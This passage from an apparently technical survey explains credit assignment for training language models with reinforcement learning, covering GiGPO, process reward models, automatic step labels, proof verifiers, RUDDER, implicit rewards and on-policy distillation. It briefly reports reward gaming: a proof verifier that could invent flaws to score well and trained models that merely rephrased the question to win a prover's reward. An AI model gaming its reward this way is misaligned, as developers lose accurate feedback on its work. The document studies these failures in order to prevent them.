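Two long runs rarely have identical histories, but agents often return to the same state, such as a web page or a room in a simulated house. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses these repeats in a method called GiGPO. Like GRPO, GiGPO starts several runs of the same task from the same situation. It then searches the runs for identical states and compares the actions the agent took in each. This requires no additional runs and no restoring of the environment to an earlier state.

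For step $t$ of run $i$, GiGPO computes a discounted return $R_t^{(i)} = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} r_k^{(i)}$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ of at most 1. If $G(s)$ is the group of all steps taken from state $s$, the step advantage is

$$A^S = \frac{R_t^{(i)} - \text{mean}(G(s))}{F}$$

where the mean is over the group's returns, and $F$ is either their standard deviation or 1. GiGPO adds this, with a weight, to the ordinary advantage of the whole run.

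Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with WebShop, a simulated online shop. In one run, the agent opened the wrong product from a page of search results, went back, opened the right one and succeeded. In another, it clicked through to the next page of results and failed. GiGPO ranks the right product first, the wrong product second and the next page last. The right product ranks above the wrong one only because the agent chose it later in the same successful run, so its reward was discounted less. With $\gamma = 1$, the two choices would receive equal credit. Discounting penalizes delay, which is useful when a wasted click causes the delay but would also penalize slow, necessary preparation.

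The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. GiGPO improved on GRPO by more than 12 per cent on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks with up to 50 steps, and by more than 9 per cent on WebShop. GiGPO's extra computation took less than 0.002 per cent of the training time.

The main risk is that two states look identical but differ in ways that matter. According to *TAPO* (2026), GiGPO groups steps by what the agent observes. The same search page may appear when the shopping basket is empty and when it already holds the wrong item, or with 30 steps left and with two. The agent's earlier history can then influence both its next action and its chance of success, which is the situation in Zhang's second proposition. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) frames the requirement as a test of whether two states are equivalent in meaning.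 A strict test leaves many steps without a comparison, while a loose one groups different situations together.

### Credit in hindsight

Another approach works backwards from the result. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$, and $h(a \mid s)$ the probability of that choice among the runs that went on to succeed. Bayes' rule gives

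$$Q(s,a) = V(s)\,\frac{h(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

If an agent chooses a certain tool 20 per cent of the time, but 40 per cent of the time in successful runs, choosing the tool doubles the agent's chance of success. This calculation does not require restoring an earlier state, but a long task rarely provides enough runs from one state to estimate $h$, the frequency in successful runs, by counting.

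HCAPO, a 2026 method that Zhang describes, brings hindsight credit to language-model agents. It extends GRPO with a language model's own assessment, made after the outcome is known. The method is therefore practical where the environment cannot be restored, but the credit depends on the model's judgement. Zhang classes such judgements as proxies unless a developer has checked them against real continuations or interventions.

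## Labelling reasoning steps to train a process reward model

Regenerating from intermediate states takes new rollouts for every answer. A developer can instead collect labels for many steps once and train a process reward model (PRM) to predict the labels of new steps. Scoring a step then takes a single pass through the network. Building a PRM involves dividing the text into steps, deciding what a label means, collecting the labels and training the model.

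### Cutting the text and training the scorer

Most developers split reasoning into steps at line breaks. DeepSeek's first objection to PRMs was that general reasoning has no clear steps, and a line break can fall in the middle of a thought. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes several alternatives, such as scoring every token, merging neighbouring steps, and placing the cuts according to the model's confidence. *StepWiser* (2025) teaches the model to divide its own reasoning into coherent chunks.

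The scorer is usually a language model too. It reads the problem and the solution up to the end of step $i$, and outputs a probability $r_i$ that the step is good. If the label $y_i$ is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[\,y_i\log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\big]$$

over the $K$ steps of each solution. A score of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the label is 1 and 2.3 if it is 0, so confident errors are expensive. Nothing in the formula determines what "good" means. The scorer learns whatever the labels measure.

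### Three meanings of a label

Take this problem: two numbers add up to 10 and their product is 21; what is the sum of their squares? The answer is 58. Suppose that a model solves the problem 60 per cent of the time, and that one of its attempts goes as follows:

| Step | Correct? | Chance of success from here | Change in that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Call the numbers $a$ and $b$, so $a+b=10$ and $ab=21$. | Yes | 60% | 0 |
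| 2. The sum of the squares is $(a+b)^2-2ab$. | Yes | 90% | +30 points |
| 3. Here $(a+b)^2=100$ and $2ab=48$. | No | 20% | −70 points |
| 4. So the answer is 52. | Follows from step 3, but wrong | 0% | −20 points |

The second column measures correctness, the third value and the fourth advantage. A reward for correctness gives step 1, which only restates the problem, as much as step 2, which finds the method. A reward for value also rewards step 1, because the problem was fairly easy to begin with, while a reward for advantage gives it nothing. After the mistake in step 3, the value is still 20 per cent because the model sometimes checks its arithmetic and recovers. Step 4 subtracts correctly from a wrong number, so human labellers need a rule for how to label steps that follow a mistake.

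### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision on a language task, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Annotators marked the first step in each solution that was wrong or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Earlier steps counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. This gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

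They trained the PRM on these labels and trained an outcome reward model only on whether the final answer was correct. They compared two ways of training the generator without a reward model. One trained it to imitate human-written solutions, which counts as process supervision because it teaches each step. The other started with a model prompted with five examples and trained it on its own solutions that reached the correct final answer.

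For each test problem they sampled 96 solutions and chose one, either from those with the most common answer or with the help of a reward model. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, where it was right, how often the reasoning still contained an error:

| Training of the generator | Choice among samples | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
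| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then training against the outcome model | Outcome model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then training against the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Final-answer training produced nearly as many right answers as imitation, but much more faulty reasoning. In one solution with the right answer, the model wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day".

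The last two rows show no benefit from human step labels over an outcome model. The difference in flawed reasoning is far smaller than the disagreement between raters, since the strictest rater's count for the PRM run was 7.1 per cent and the most lenient's was 0.5 per cent. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a bad step was easier for the outcome model than working out the final answer. Its predictions after each step agreed with the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with its own training labels only 77 per cent. They warn that this pattern may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps more often lead to good results.

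Their reinforcement learning was also simpler than the policy-gradient methods described so far. In the PRM version, the program generated 96 candidates at each step and kept the one with the highest score. The model then learned to imitate the finished solutions.

### PRM800K

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 human labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset. GPT-4 generated the solutions, one step per line.

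Labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative, and usually stopped at the first negative one. They were told to mark a correct, easily checked step as positive if it moved the solution forward and neutral if it did not. The labels therefore mixed correctness with progress. However, counting neutral steps as positive worked best for scoring whole solutions, which removed the distinction between the two labels.

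The researchers chose solutions to label that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, so the PRM must have misscored at least one step. Random solutions often contain obvious errors, and labelling those does little to improve the PRM. The researchers retrained the PRM after each round of labelling. In a smaller simulation, with a large PRM replacing the human labellers, each label on a solution chosen this way was worth about 2.6 labels on random solutions.

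The finished PRM selected a correct answer for 78.2 per cent of 500 held-out MATH problems when choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem. On recent school and competition exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions per question, it selected a correct answer 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for the outcome model and 61.3 per cent for a majority vote.

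The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the simulation also allowed a fairer comparison. The large PRM labelled the same solutions either step by step or as a whole, and small reward models learned from one kind of label or the other. Those that learned from step labels were better at choosing solutions at every dataset size. The results also suggest that a small amount of step supervision works about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision. Lightman and colleagues use this to explain why Uesato's team found similar answer accuracy with the two kinds of supervision.

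Lightman and colleagues used the PRM to rank solutions from a fixed generator and never trained the generator against it. The generator therefore could not adapt to the PRM's mistakes. Reinforcement learning changes the generator in whatever direction raises the score, so a PRM can work well for selection and badly for training. The study is strong evidence that step labels produce better scorers of mathematical solutions, but it provides no evidence about using those scorers in training.

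### Math-Shepherd's automatic labels

Human labelling on this scale is expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with rollouts. From the end of each step, a model called the completer finishes the solution $N$ times and reaches the answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$. The soft label for the step is the share of these that match the correct answer $a^*$, a rollout estimate of value like VinePPO's. The hard label is

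$$y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} $$

The hard label is meant to be closer to correctness, because a sound step can lead to the right answer and a fatal mistake can't. But a single lucky continuation is enough to label a wrong step as good. If the completer recovers from the mistake with probability $p$ in each of $N$ continuations, the hard label is wrong with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. For step 3 in the example above, with $p = 0.2$, that is 59 per cent for four continuations and 83 per cent for eight. On hard problems, a correct step can also be labelled as bad. If the completer succeeds only 5 per cent of the time from a correct step, all eight continuations fail with a probability of 66 per cent. Adding continuations makes this second error rarer and the first more common.

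Wang and colleagues compared the hard labels with their own judgements of 160 steps from GSM8K. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the labels matched their judgements 86 per cent of the time at $N=4$. They matched less often with more continuations, probably because the completer had more chances to recover from a wrong step by luck. For the full dataset, they labelled about 440,000 solutions using a 7-billion-parameter completer with $N=8$, so the 86 per cent figure does not apply exactly to the training data.

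Unlike Lightman's team, they also used the PRM for reinforcement learning, giving a reward at the end of every step. They compared this with PPO against an outcome reward model:

| Training of Mistral-7B | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| PPO with an outcome reward model | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| PPO with a reward for each step | 84.1% | 33.0% |

Step rewards added about two points to the gain from outcome rewards. Before reinforcement learning, choosing solutions with the PRM had beaten a simple majority vote by 2.2 points. Afterwards, when each method chose among 256 of the new model's solutions to each MATH problem, the PRM was right 41.1 per cent of the time and the vote 42.3 per cent. Wang and colleagues conclude that a PRM trained on the original model's solutions was no longer good enough to evaluate the improved model's solutions.

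Later work tries to produce such labels with less computation or fewer errors. OmegaPRM, which Liu and colleagues describe in their survey, uses binary search to find the first error. It tests continuations from the middle of the solution, then searches the later half if any succeed and the earlier half if none do, so a solution of 16 steps needs about four tests instead of 16. If a continuation happens to recover from a mistake, the search moves past that mistake. *Athena* (2025) labels each step with both a weak and a strong completer and keeps only the labels on which they agree. This makes sense because a strong completer is more likely to repair a mistake, while a weak one is more likely to fail from a correct step.

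### Rollouts, model judges and people compared

Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team tried to build a PRM from rollout labels and were disappointed by the result. To find out why, they trained otherwise similar PRMs on three sets of labels. The first two sets covered the same 860,000 solutions, one labelled with rollouts and the other by a language model that judged each step directly. The third set was PRM800K.

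They tested each PRM in two ways. The first test measured how often the final answer was right when the PRM chose the best of eight solutions. The second used a benchmark called ProcessBench, in which the PRM had to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there was none. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and on correct solutions.

| Source of labels | Solutions | Best of eight | Finding the first error |
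|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The ranking reverses between the two tests. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, which they found more often on harder problems. A PRM that detects the fault gives the solution a low score, which counts against the PRM in the first test because only the answer matters there, whereas a PRM that has learned to predict success does not penalise the fault. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, the PRM trained on human labels found the error 38 per cent of the time, and one trained on the public Math-Shepherd data only 4 per cent. The differences in the first test are also small, and none of the three PRMs did better than a majority vote, which scored 66.2 per cent.

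The comparison between rollouts and the model judge is cleaner than comparing either with the human labels, because both labelled the same solutions. The human labels cover only GPT-4's solutions to MATH problems. If anything, that makes their lead on harder problems from other sources more impressive.

Combining rollout labels with the judge's labels helped. When the team kept only solutions where rollouts and the judge agreed on the location of the error, about 40 per cent remained, and a PRM trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. On a larger dataset filtered in the same way, hard labels clearly outperformed soft ones. The best rule for hard labels was the most lenient, counting a step as wrong only if all eight continuations failed. Any stricter rule made both test results worse, which suggests that labelling correct steps as wrong did more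 harm than missing some errors.

A 7-billion-parameter PRM built with these lessons scored 73.5 at finding errors and 67.6 per cent in the best-of-eight test. As with PRM800K, the study tested the PRM only on judging reasoning and selecting answers. Labels that miss faulty reasoning may still be useful to a developer who only wants a model to reach more correct answers.

### Rewarding progress under a different model

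Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, do want correct answers, and they reject step correctness as the target. A model may need to write trivial or even wrong steps on the way to a solution. They reward progress instead, the third meaning of a label, but measure it under a separate model called the prover. With $\pi$ for the model in training and $\mu$ for the prover, the number that multiplies each step's gradient is

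$$Q^{\pi}(s_h,a_h) + \alpha\,A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)$$

The first term is the usual expected final reward. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, is the change in the prover's chance of success when it takes over after the step instead of before it.

The prover has to differ from the model in training. If they are the same, then because $A^\pi = Q^\pi - V^\pi$, the sum becomes

$$(1+\alpha)\,Q^{\pi}(s_h,a_h) - \alpha\,V^{\pi}(s_h)$$

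The value $V^\pi(s_h)$ does not depend on the chosen step, so it is only a baseline. The average update is $1+\alpha$ times the update from the final reward alone.

A very strong prover is no use either, because it solves the problem whatever the previous step was, and its chance of success barely changes. A very weak one fails from everywhere. Setlur and colleagues suggest making a prover from the model itself by letting it try $K$ times and keeping the best attempt, which raises a success rate of $p$ to $1-(1-p)^K$. The effect depends on how hard the problem is:

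| Success rate after a worse and a better step | Gap with 1 try | Gap with 4 tries | Gap with 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 10% | 8 points | 27 points | 49 points |
| 30% and 50% | 20 points | 18 points | Almost 0 |

On hard problems, extra attempts make the difference between steps easier to see, but on easier ones too many attempts erase it. In tests where a verifier guided a search through possible solutions, four attempts worked best. Their theorem describes a good prover in general terms as one whose advantages vary widely among the steps the model might take and do not contradict the model's own advantages too strongly.

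In this formula, each step receives only its own progress. If the training program instead treated progress as an ordinary reward and credited each step with all later rewards, the terms would cancel to $R - V^{\mu}(s_h)$, and the prover would again serve only as a baseline. The method works because it departs from the final reward and favours steps that help the prover, even where they do not yet help the model. This speeds up learning when the prover is a good guide, but misdirects it when the two models need different steps.

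Setlur and colleagues used rollouts to train networks that predict the prover's advantages, then tested them with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters on problems from MATH. Reinforcement learning with progress rewards raised accuracy by 11 per cent for the smaller model and 15 per cent for the larger, more than 7 per cent better than with an outcome reward model. It matched the outcome reward model's accuracy with about a fifth to a sixth of the training samples, not counting the rollouts needed to train the networks. The best prover for both models was the 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, so a weaker model can guide a stronger one.

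The gain also extended to variety. With up to 128 attempts per problem, the smaller model trained on progress rewards found at least one right answer more often than the one trained on outcome rewards. With 64 or more attempts, the model trained on outcome rewards did worse than it had before reinforcement learning. In a failed variant, the reward was a strong prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance, and the trained models only rephrased the question. A strong prover can still solve a rephrased question, so this useless step received a high reward.

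### Judges that reason about each step

The PRMs described so far read a step and output a number. A generative judge is a language model that writes an analysis of the step before giving a verdict. *StepWiser* uses reinforcement learning to train such a judge to match labels that show whether a chunk of reasoning helped, based on comparing rollout outcomes. This judge evaluated steps better than models trained by imitation on fixed labels.

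Other methods avoid rollouts. *ScalePRM* (2025) works without known answers. A model checks the same solution up to 16 times, and the agreement among the checks determines which verdict becomes training data. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a judge model write a verdict for every step and one for the final answer, but rewards only the verdict on the final answer. The idea is that a judge will predict the outcome better if it assesses the steps accurately, much as Uesato's outcome model came to agree with human step labels. But the reward does not penalise a judge that predicts the outcome well and labels the steps carelessly.

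The reliability of labels from model judges depends on how clear the question put to the judge is. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for a system that searches documents to answer questions, using step labels from the model QwQ-32B. On 50 trajectories, the research team's labels agreed with the model's 84 per cent of the time. A second check, with a frontier model, measured agreement by kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the judge had to decide whether a thought added useful information. Reasoning steps made up just 10 per cent of the check, but nearly every step in a mathematics solution is of this kind.

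Liu and colleagues find in their survey that generative judges typically outperform number-only scorers built on the same model, but are slower. They also report that PRMs are often better than outcome models for selection and search, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes work better.

### Checking proofs

Rollout labels require a known final answer, a target that *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes them as anchored to. A proof has no separate answer to serve as that target, because the statement to prove is already known. For proofs written in ordinary language, *LeanPRM* (2026) grounds its step labels in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically.

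Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model to verify proofs. The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and gives the whole proof a score of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor gaps and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. They trained it on proofs that experts had scored, with a reward of $1-|s'-s|$ for a predicted score $s'$ and an expert score $s$.

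The verifier could earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score but inventing the flaw. The team therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the listed problems existed and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. The meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate.

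The proof generator then trained with GRPO against the verifier. It also had to assess its own proof, and its reward was

$$0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}}$$

where $R_{\text{self}}$ is high if the self-assessment matches the verifier's score and describes real problems. A generator that writes a worthless proof and admits it can earn 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect earns nothing. Although the verifier examines individual steps, it returns a single score for the proof, and GRPO spreads the resulting credit evenly over the tokens. Checking the steps makes the final reward more accurate without dividing it more finely.

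As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find. Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyse each new proof many times, and had the meta-verifier confirm or reject the problems the verifier reported. A proof received a low score if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave that score, and a score of 1 if no analysis found a real problem. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human labels entirely.

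The model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad using a large search at test time, revising its proofs for up to 16 rounds and checking each one 64 times. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Experts marked the selected proofs, so the scores did not depend on the verifier that had supplied the reward.

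## Deriving token-level signals without step labels

Step labels are expensive, and a PRM trained on them can go out of date as the generator improves, as Math-Shepherd's did. Developers can instead compute a signal for each token from the final rewards, the probabilities that language models assign to the token, or both. Some of these signals only divide up the final reward, while others depend on what a second model has learned.

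### Rewarding changes in a predicted score

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, divide a final reward among the steps that make it predictable. A network reads a trajectory one step at a time and predicts the final reward $R$ after each step. If $g_t$ is its prediction after step $t$, with $g_{-1} = 0$, the step receives

$$\tilde r_t = g_t - g_{t-1}$$

At the end, the program gives the remaining difference $R - g_{T-1}$ as a reward, so the new rewards always add up to $R$. Because every trajectory keeps its total reward, the best policy stays the same no matter how poor the predictions are.

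If the predictions are exact, the expected future reward after any step is zero. The immediate reward then contains all the credit for the step, and learning reduces to averaging it. For text, this exact reward equals $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, the advantage, so RUDDER targets the same quantity as a one-step critic. However, its network learns from the actual rewards of complete trajectories rather than from its own later predictions. The network is also an LSTM, whose memory changes only in response to relevant inputs. A network that evaluates each state separately makes slightly different errors each time, and each change in the error becomes a spurious reward.

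Despite the guarantee about the best policy, using the immediate reward alone can push the policy in the wrong direction when the prediction $g$ has errors, as with a one-step critic. Crediting each step with all later redistributed rewards avoids this, but $g$ then serves only as a baseline.

Adding RUDDER to PPO raised final scores in 29 of 52 Atari games and lowered them in 23. The gains were clearest where rewards came late, as in Bowling, where RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that RUDDER's LSTM has trouble with very long sequences. They trained it on chunks of 500 frames, while a long reasoning answer has many times that number of tokens.

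*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several successors. One uses least squares to fit step rewards so that they sum to the known totals, and Jia's team later proved its theorem for this method. Another fits them on random subsets of the steps to save computation. The simplest divides the return evenly among the steps, which returns to uniform credit.

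### Rewards from the ratio of two language models

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, obtain token rewards from a model trained only on whether final answers are correct. They assume that the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a particular form, the scaled logarithm of a ratio between two language models' probabilities:

$$r_\phi(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

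The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ stays fixed, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that $r_\phi$ is high for correct answers and low for wrong ones, for example by treating $1/(1+e^{-r_\phi})$ as the predicted probability of a correct answer. Each term of the sum is one token's reward.

Suppose a model answers "What is 3 + 4 × 2?" with "7 × 2 = 14". It has added before multiplying. The probabilities below are invented, "× 2" counts as one token, and $\beta$ is 1:

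| Token | Reference model | Outcome-trained model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| × 2 | 0.90 | 0.81 | −0.11 |
| = | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 14 | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.10 |
| Whole answer | 0.346 | 0.034 | −2.31 |

Each probability in the last row is the product of those above it, and the last log-ratio is the sum of the four above it, apart from rounding. Nearly all the negative reward goes to "7", where the mistake happens. The wrong result "14" gets a small positive reward because it follows correctly from "7 × 2".

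The sum of the rewards up to token $t$ also has a meaning. Yuan and colleagues prove that

$$\sum_{i \le t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})} = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta} \mid y_{\le t}\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average of $r_\phi$ over all the ways the reference model might finish the answer, with extra weight on the highest-scoring ones. It lies between the plain average, which soft rollout labels estimate, and the maximum, which hard labels estimate. The equation holds for any two language models, even untrained ones, so it guarantees only that the partial scores agree with the model's own final score. Whether that score is right and the blame is on the right token depends on what the model has learned from the outcomes.

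In the experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems. The researchers trained several scorers on these solutions and used them to choose among 4 to 64 solutions to problems from MATH. The best scorer was trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions and chose correctly 50.4 per cent of the time on average. A re-creation of Math-Shepherd with the same data reached 47.8 per cent. A scorer trained on single solutions reached 48.4 per cent with about one thirty-ninth of Math-Shepherd's computation. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no improvement. Training made the best scorer less accurate at writing its own solutions, with accuracy falling from 45.2 to 25.8 per cent.

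### PRIME

An implicit PRM can be kept up to date using only the final rewards that reinforcement learning already produces, whereas an ordinary PRM needs new step labels. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a method called PRIME. According to *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME*, the description of the resulting model, the policy and the PRM start as copies of the same fine-tuned model. In each round, the policy generates answers, a verifier checks them, and the PRM scores their tokens and trains on the verifier's results. The policy is then updated using the verifier's and the PRM's rewards combined.

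*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains that PRIME keeps only questions with both right and wrong answers, and compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. A token's process credit is a return, so it includes the rewards of later tokens. In the example, without discounting, "7" would receive −2.31 and "× 2" only −0.01, because the later reward of +0.10 nearly cancels the −0.11 for "× 2" itself.

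The trained model scored 15.1 per cent higher on average than the fine-tuned model it started from. It also beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven reasoning benchmarks with a tenth of that model's training data. Neither result shows how much the token rewards contributed, because training on final rewards alone would also have improved the model.

### A teacher's probability for every token

If a stronger model is available, its probabilities can provide the signal directly. In on-policy distillation, the model in training (the student) writes an answer, and the stronger model (the teacher) computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The token's advantage is

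$$\hat A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

On average, this is the negative KL divergence between student and teacher, so the method amounts to a KL penalty with the teacher in place of the original model. It assumes that the teacher's probabilities are good guidance even after text that the teacher would not have written. The same log-ratios become advantages when the student is in the second column of the table above and the teacher is in the third.

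Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, shows such a signal on a real answer from a student model. Asked how many ice cubes remained in a frying pan, the student did plain arithmetic without accounting for melting. The teacher model penalised tokens that began misleading phrases most heavily. It barely penalised the wrong final answer because that answer was predictable from the preceding text.

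The company first trained Qwen3-8B-Base to imitate 400,000 solutions, which brought it to 60 per cent on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70 per cent. Extrapolating from earlier progress, the company estimated that reaching the same score by further imitation would have required about 2 million examples and 9 to 30 times as much computation as distillation. The lower figure excludes the computation a teacher would need to write the examples. In an earlier experiment by the Qwen team, reinforcement learning reached 67.6 per cent in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4 per cent in 1,800.

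In a more controlled test, Thinking Machines Lab used the same starting model for both methods. It trained the model for 70 steps with reinforcement learning, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the starting model. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than 10 steps. Counting shorter texts and smaller batches as well, the company estimates that the copy needed 50 to 100 times less compute. This estimate excludes the compute that reinforcement learning used to find the strategy being copied.

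A student can also learn traits from its teacher that have little to do with correctness. In LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), a student learned to reason as briefly as its teacher without any task reward and without losing performance. Thinking Machines Lab used an earlier version of a model as the teacher to restore the model's instruction-following score, which had dropped from 85 to 79 per cent during training on company documents. Distillation raised the score to 83 per cent, and the model kept its new knowledge.

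### The same model as teacher

Self-distillation does not require a stronger model. The program gives the model extra information, such as the correct answer $y^*$, and compares its probabilities with and without it:

$$\log b_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y^*, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token gets a positive signal if the model assigns it a higher probability when given the answer. Computing this signal takes one extra pass through the model and no further rollouts. The method assumes that including the answer in the input raises the probability of useful steps, even ones the model could not have generated reliably without it.

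SDPO, which Jonas Hübotter and colleagues introduced in January 2026, derives token-level signals without step labels. *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared it with GRPO. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, SDPO scored 48.2 per cent on AIME 2024 and GRPO scored 46.4 per cent. With Phi-4-mini, they scored 13.0 and 12.0 per cent, respectively.

### When the teacher is wrong

Thinking Machines Lab calls the teacher's signal "unhackable" because a student can score well only by producing outputs to which the teacher assigns high probability. This rules out some forms of exploitation, but it also makes the student copy the teacher's mistakes.

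In the toy problem with 50 independent choices, suppose the teacher chooses well 80 per cent of the time, except at choice 17, where it does so only 20 per cent of the time. A student trained only on the teacher's probabilities ends up with the same rates. Its average score rises from 25 to 39.4, but its rate of good choices at choice 17 falls from 50 to 20 per cent.

Adding the final reward can correct this. If training maximises the number of good choices minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the teacher, the student's odds of choosing well are the teacher's odds times $e^{1/\beta}$. At choice 17, that gives a success rate of 40 per cent for $\beta = 1$ and 97 per cent for $\beta = 0.2$. Shen and colleagues distinguish in the same way between pure distillation, which replaces the reward as the objective, and hybrids with GRPO, which keep it.

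Self-distillation can give misleading token-level signals even when the teacher is given the correct answer. Li and colleagues tested a version of their method in which the self-distillation signal alone determined whether training made a token more or less likely. Training reinforced some tokens in wrong solutions because they looked related to the correct answer. The reward at first rose faster than with any other version, then fell after about 150 steps. On AIME 2024 this version scored 43.0 per cent, below GRPO.

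The blog post *On Policy Distillation* (2026), which summarizes the paper *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, describes the token-level signal as surprisingly brittle on long tasks. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues consider it an open question which teacher to use and what extra information to give a model that teaches itself.

### Eligibility traces in GRPO-λ

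Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, try to get the benefits of generalized advantage estimation without a critic. They use eligibility traces, an older device that keeps a fading record of past steps. When a temporal-difference error $\delta_t$ arrives, it updates the current step fully, the previous one with weight $\lambda$, the one before with $\lambda^2$, and so on:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \sum_t \delta_t \sum_{l=0}^{t} \lambda^l\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t-l} \mid s_{t-l})$$

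This is the same sum as before in a different order. But computing $\delta_t$ requires a critic, so the method replaces it at every token with the answer's GRPO advantage $\hat A$. Collecting the terms for token $k$ of a $T$-token answer, counted from 0, gives it a weight of

$$\hat A\,\big(1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{T-1-k}\big) = \hat A\,\frac{1-\lambda^{T-k}}{1-\lambda}$$

before clipping. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the last token has a weight of $\hat A$, while tokens far from the end have nearly $100\hat A$. The weight depends on a token's position and not on what the token is.

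A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 45.1 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks with GRPO-λ and 42.9 per cent with GRPO. GRPO-λ also improved three smaller models, by 1.2 to 5.8 points, but it made training less stable. These gains may not come from better credit assignment. Parthasarathi and colleagues also tested a variant that multiplies each token's update by $1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^k$, which favours late tokens instead of early ones. It worked about equally well, although reversing the emphasis should have mattered if the gains came from finding the decisive tokens.

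### Bayesian updates in OPPO

OPPO, the method of Li and colleagues, turns the self-distillation signal into a running estimate of the chance of success. Write $V_t$ for that chance before token $t$. Bayes' rule updates its odds with each new token:

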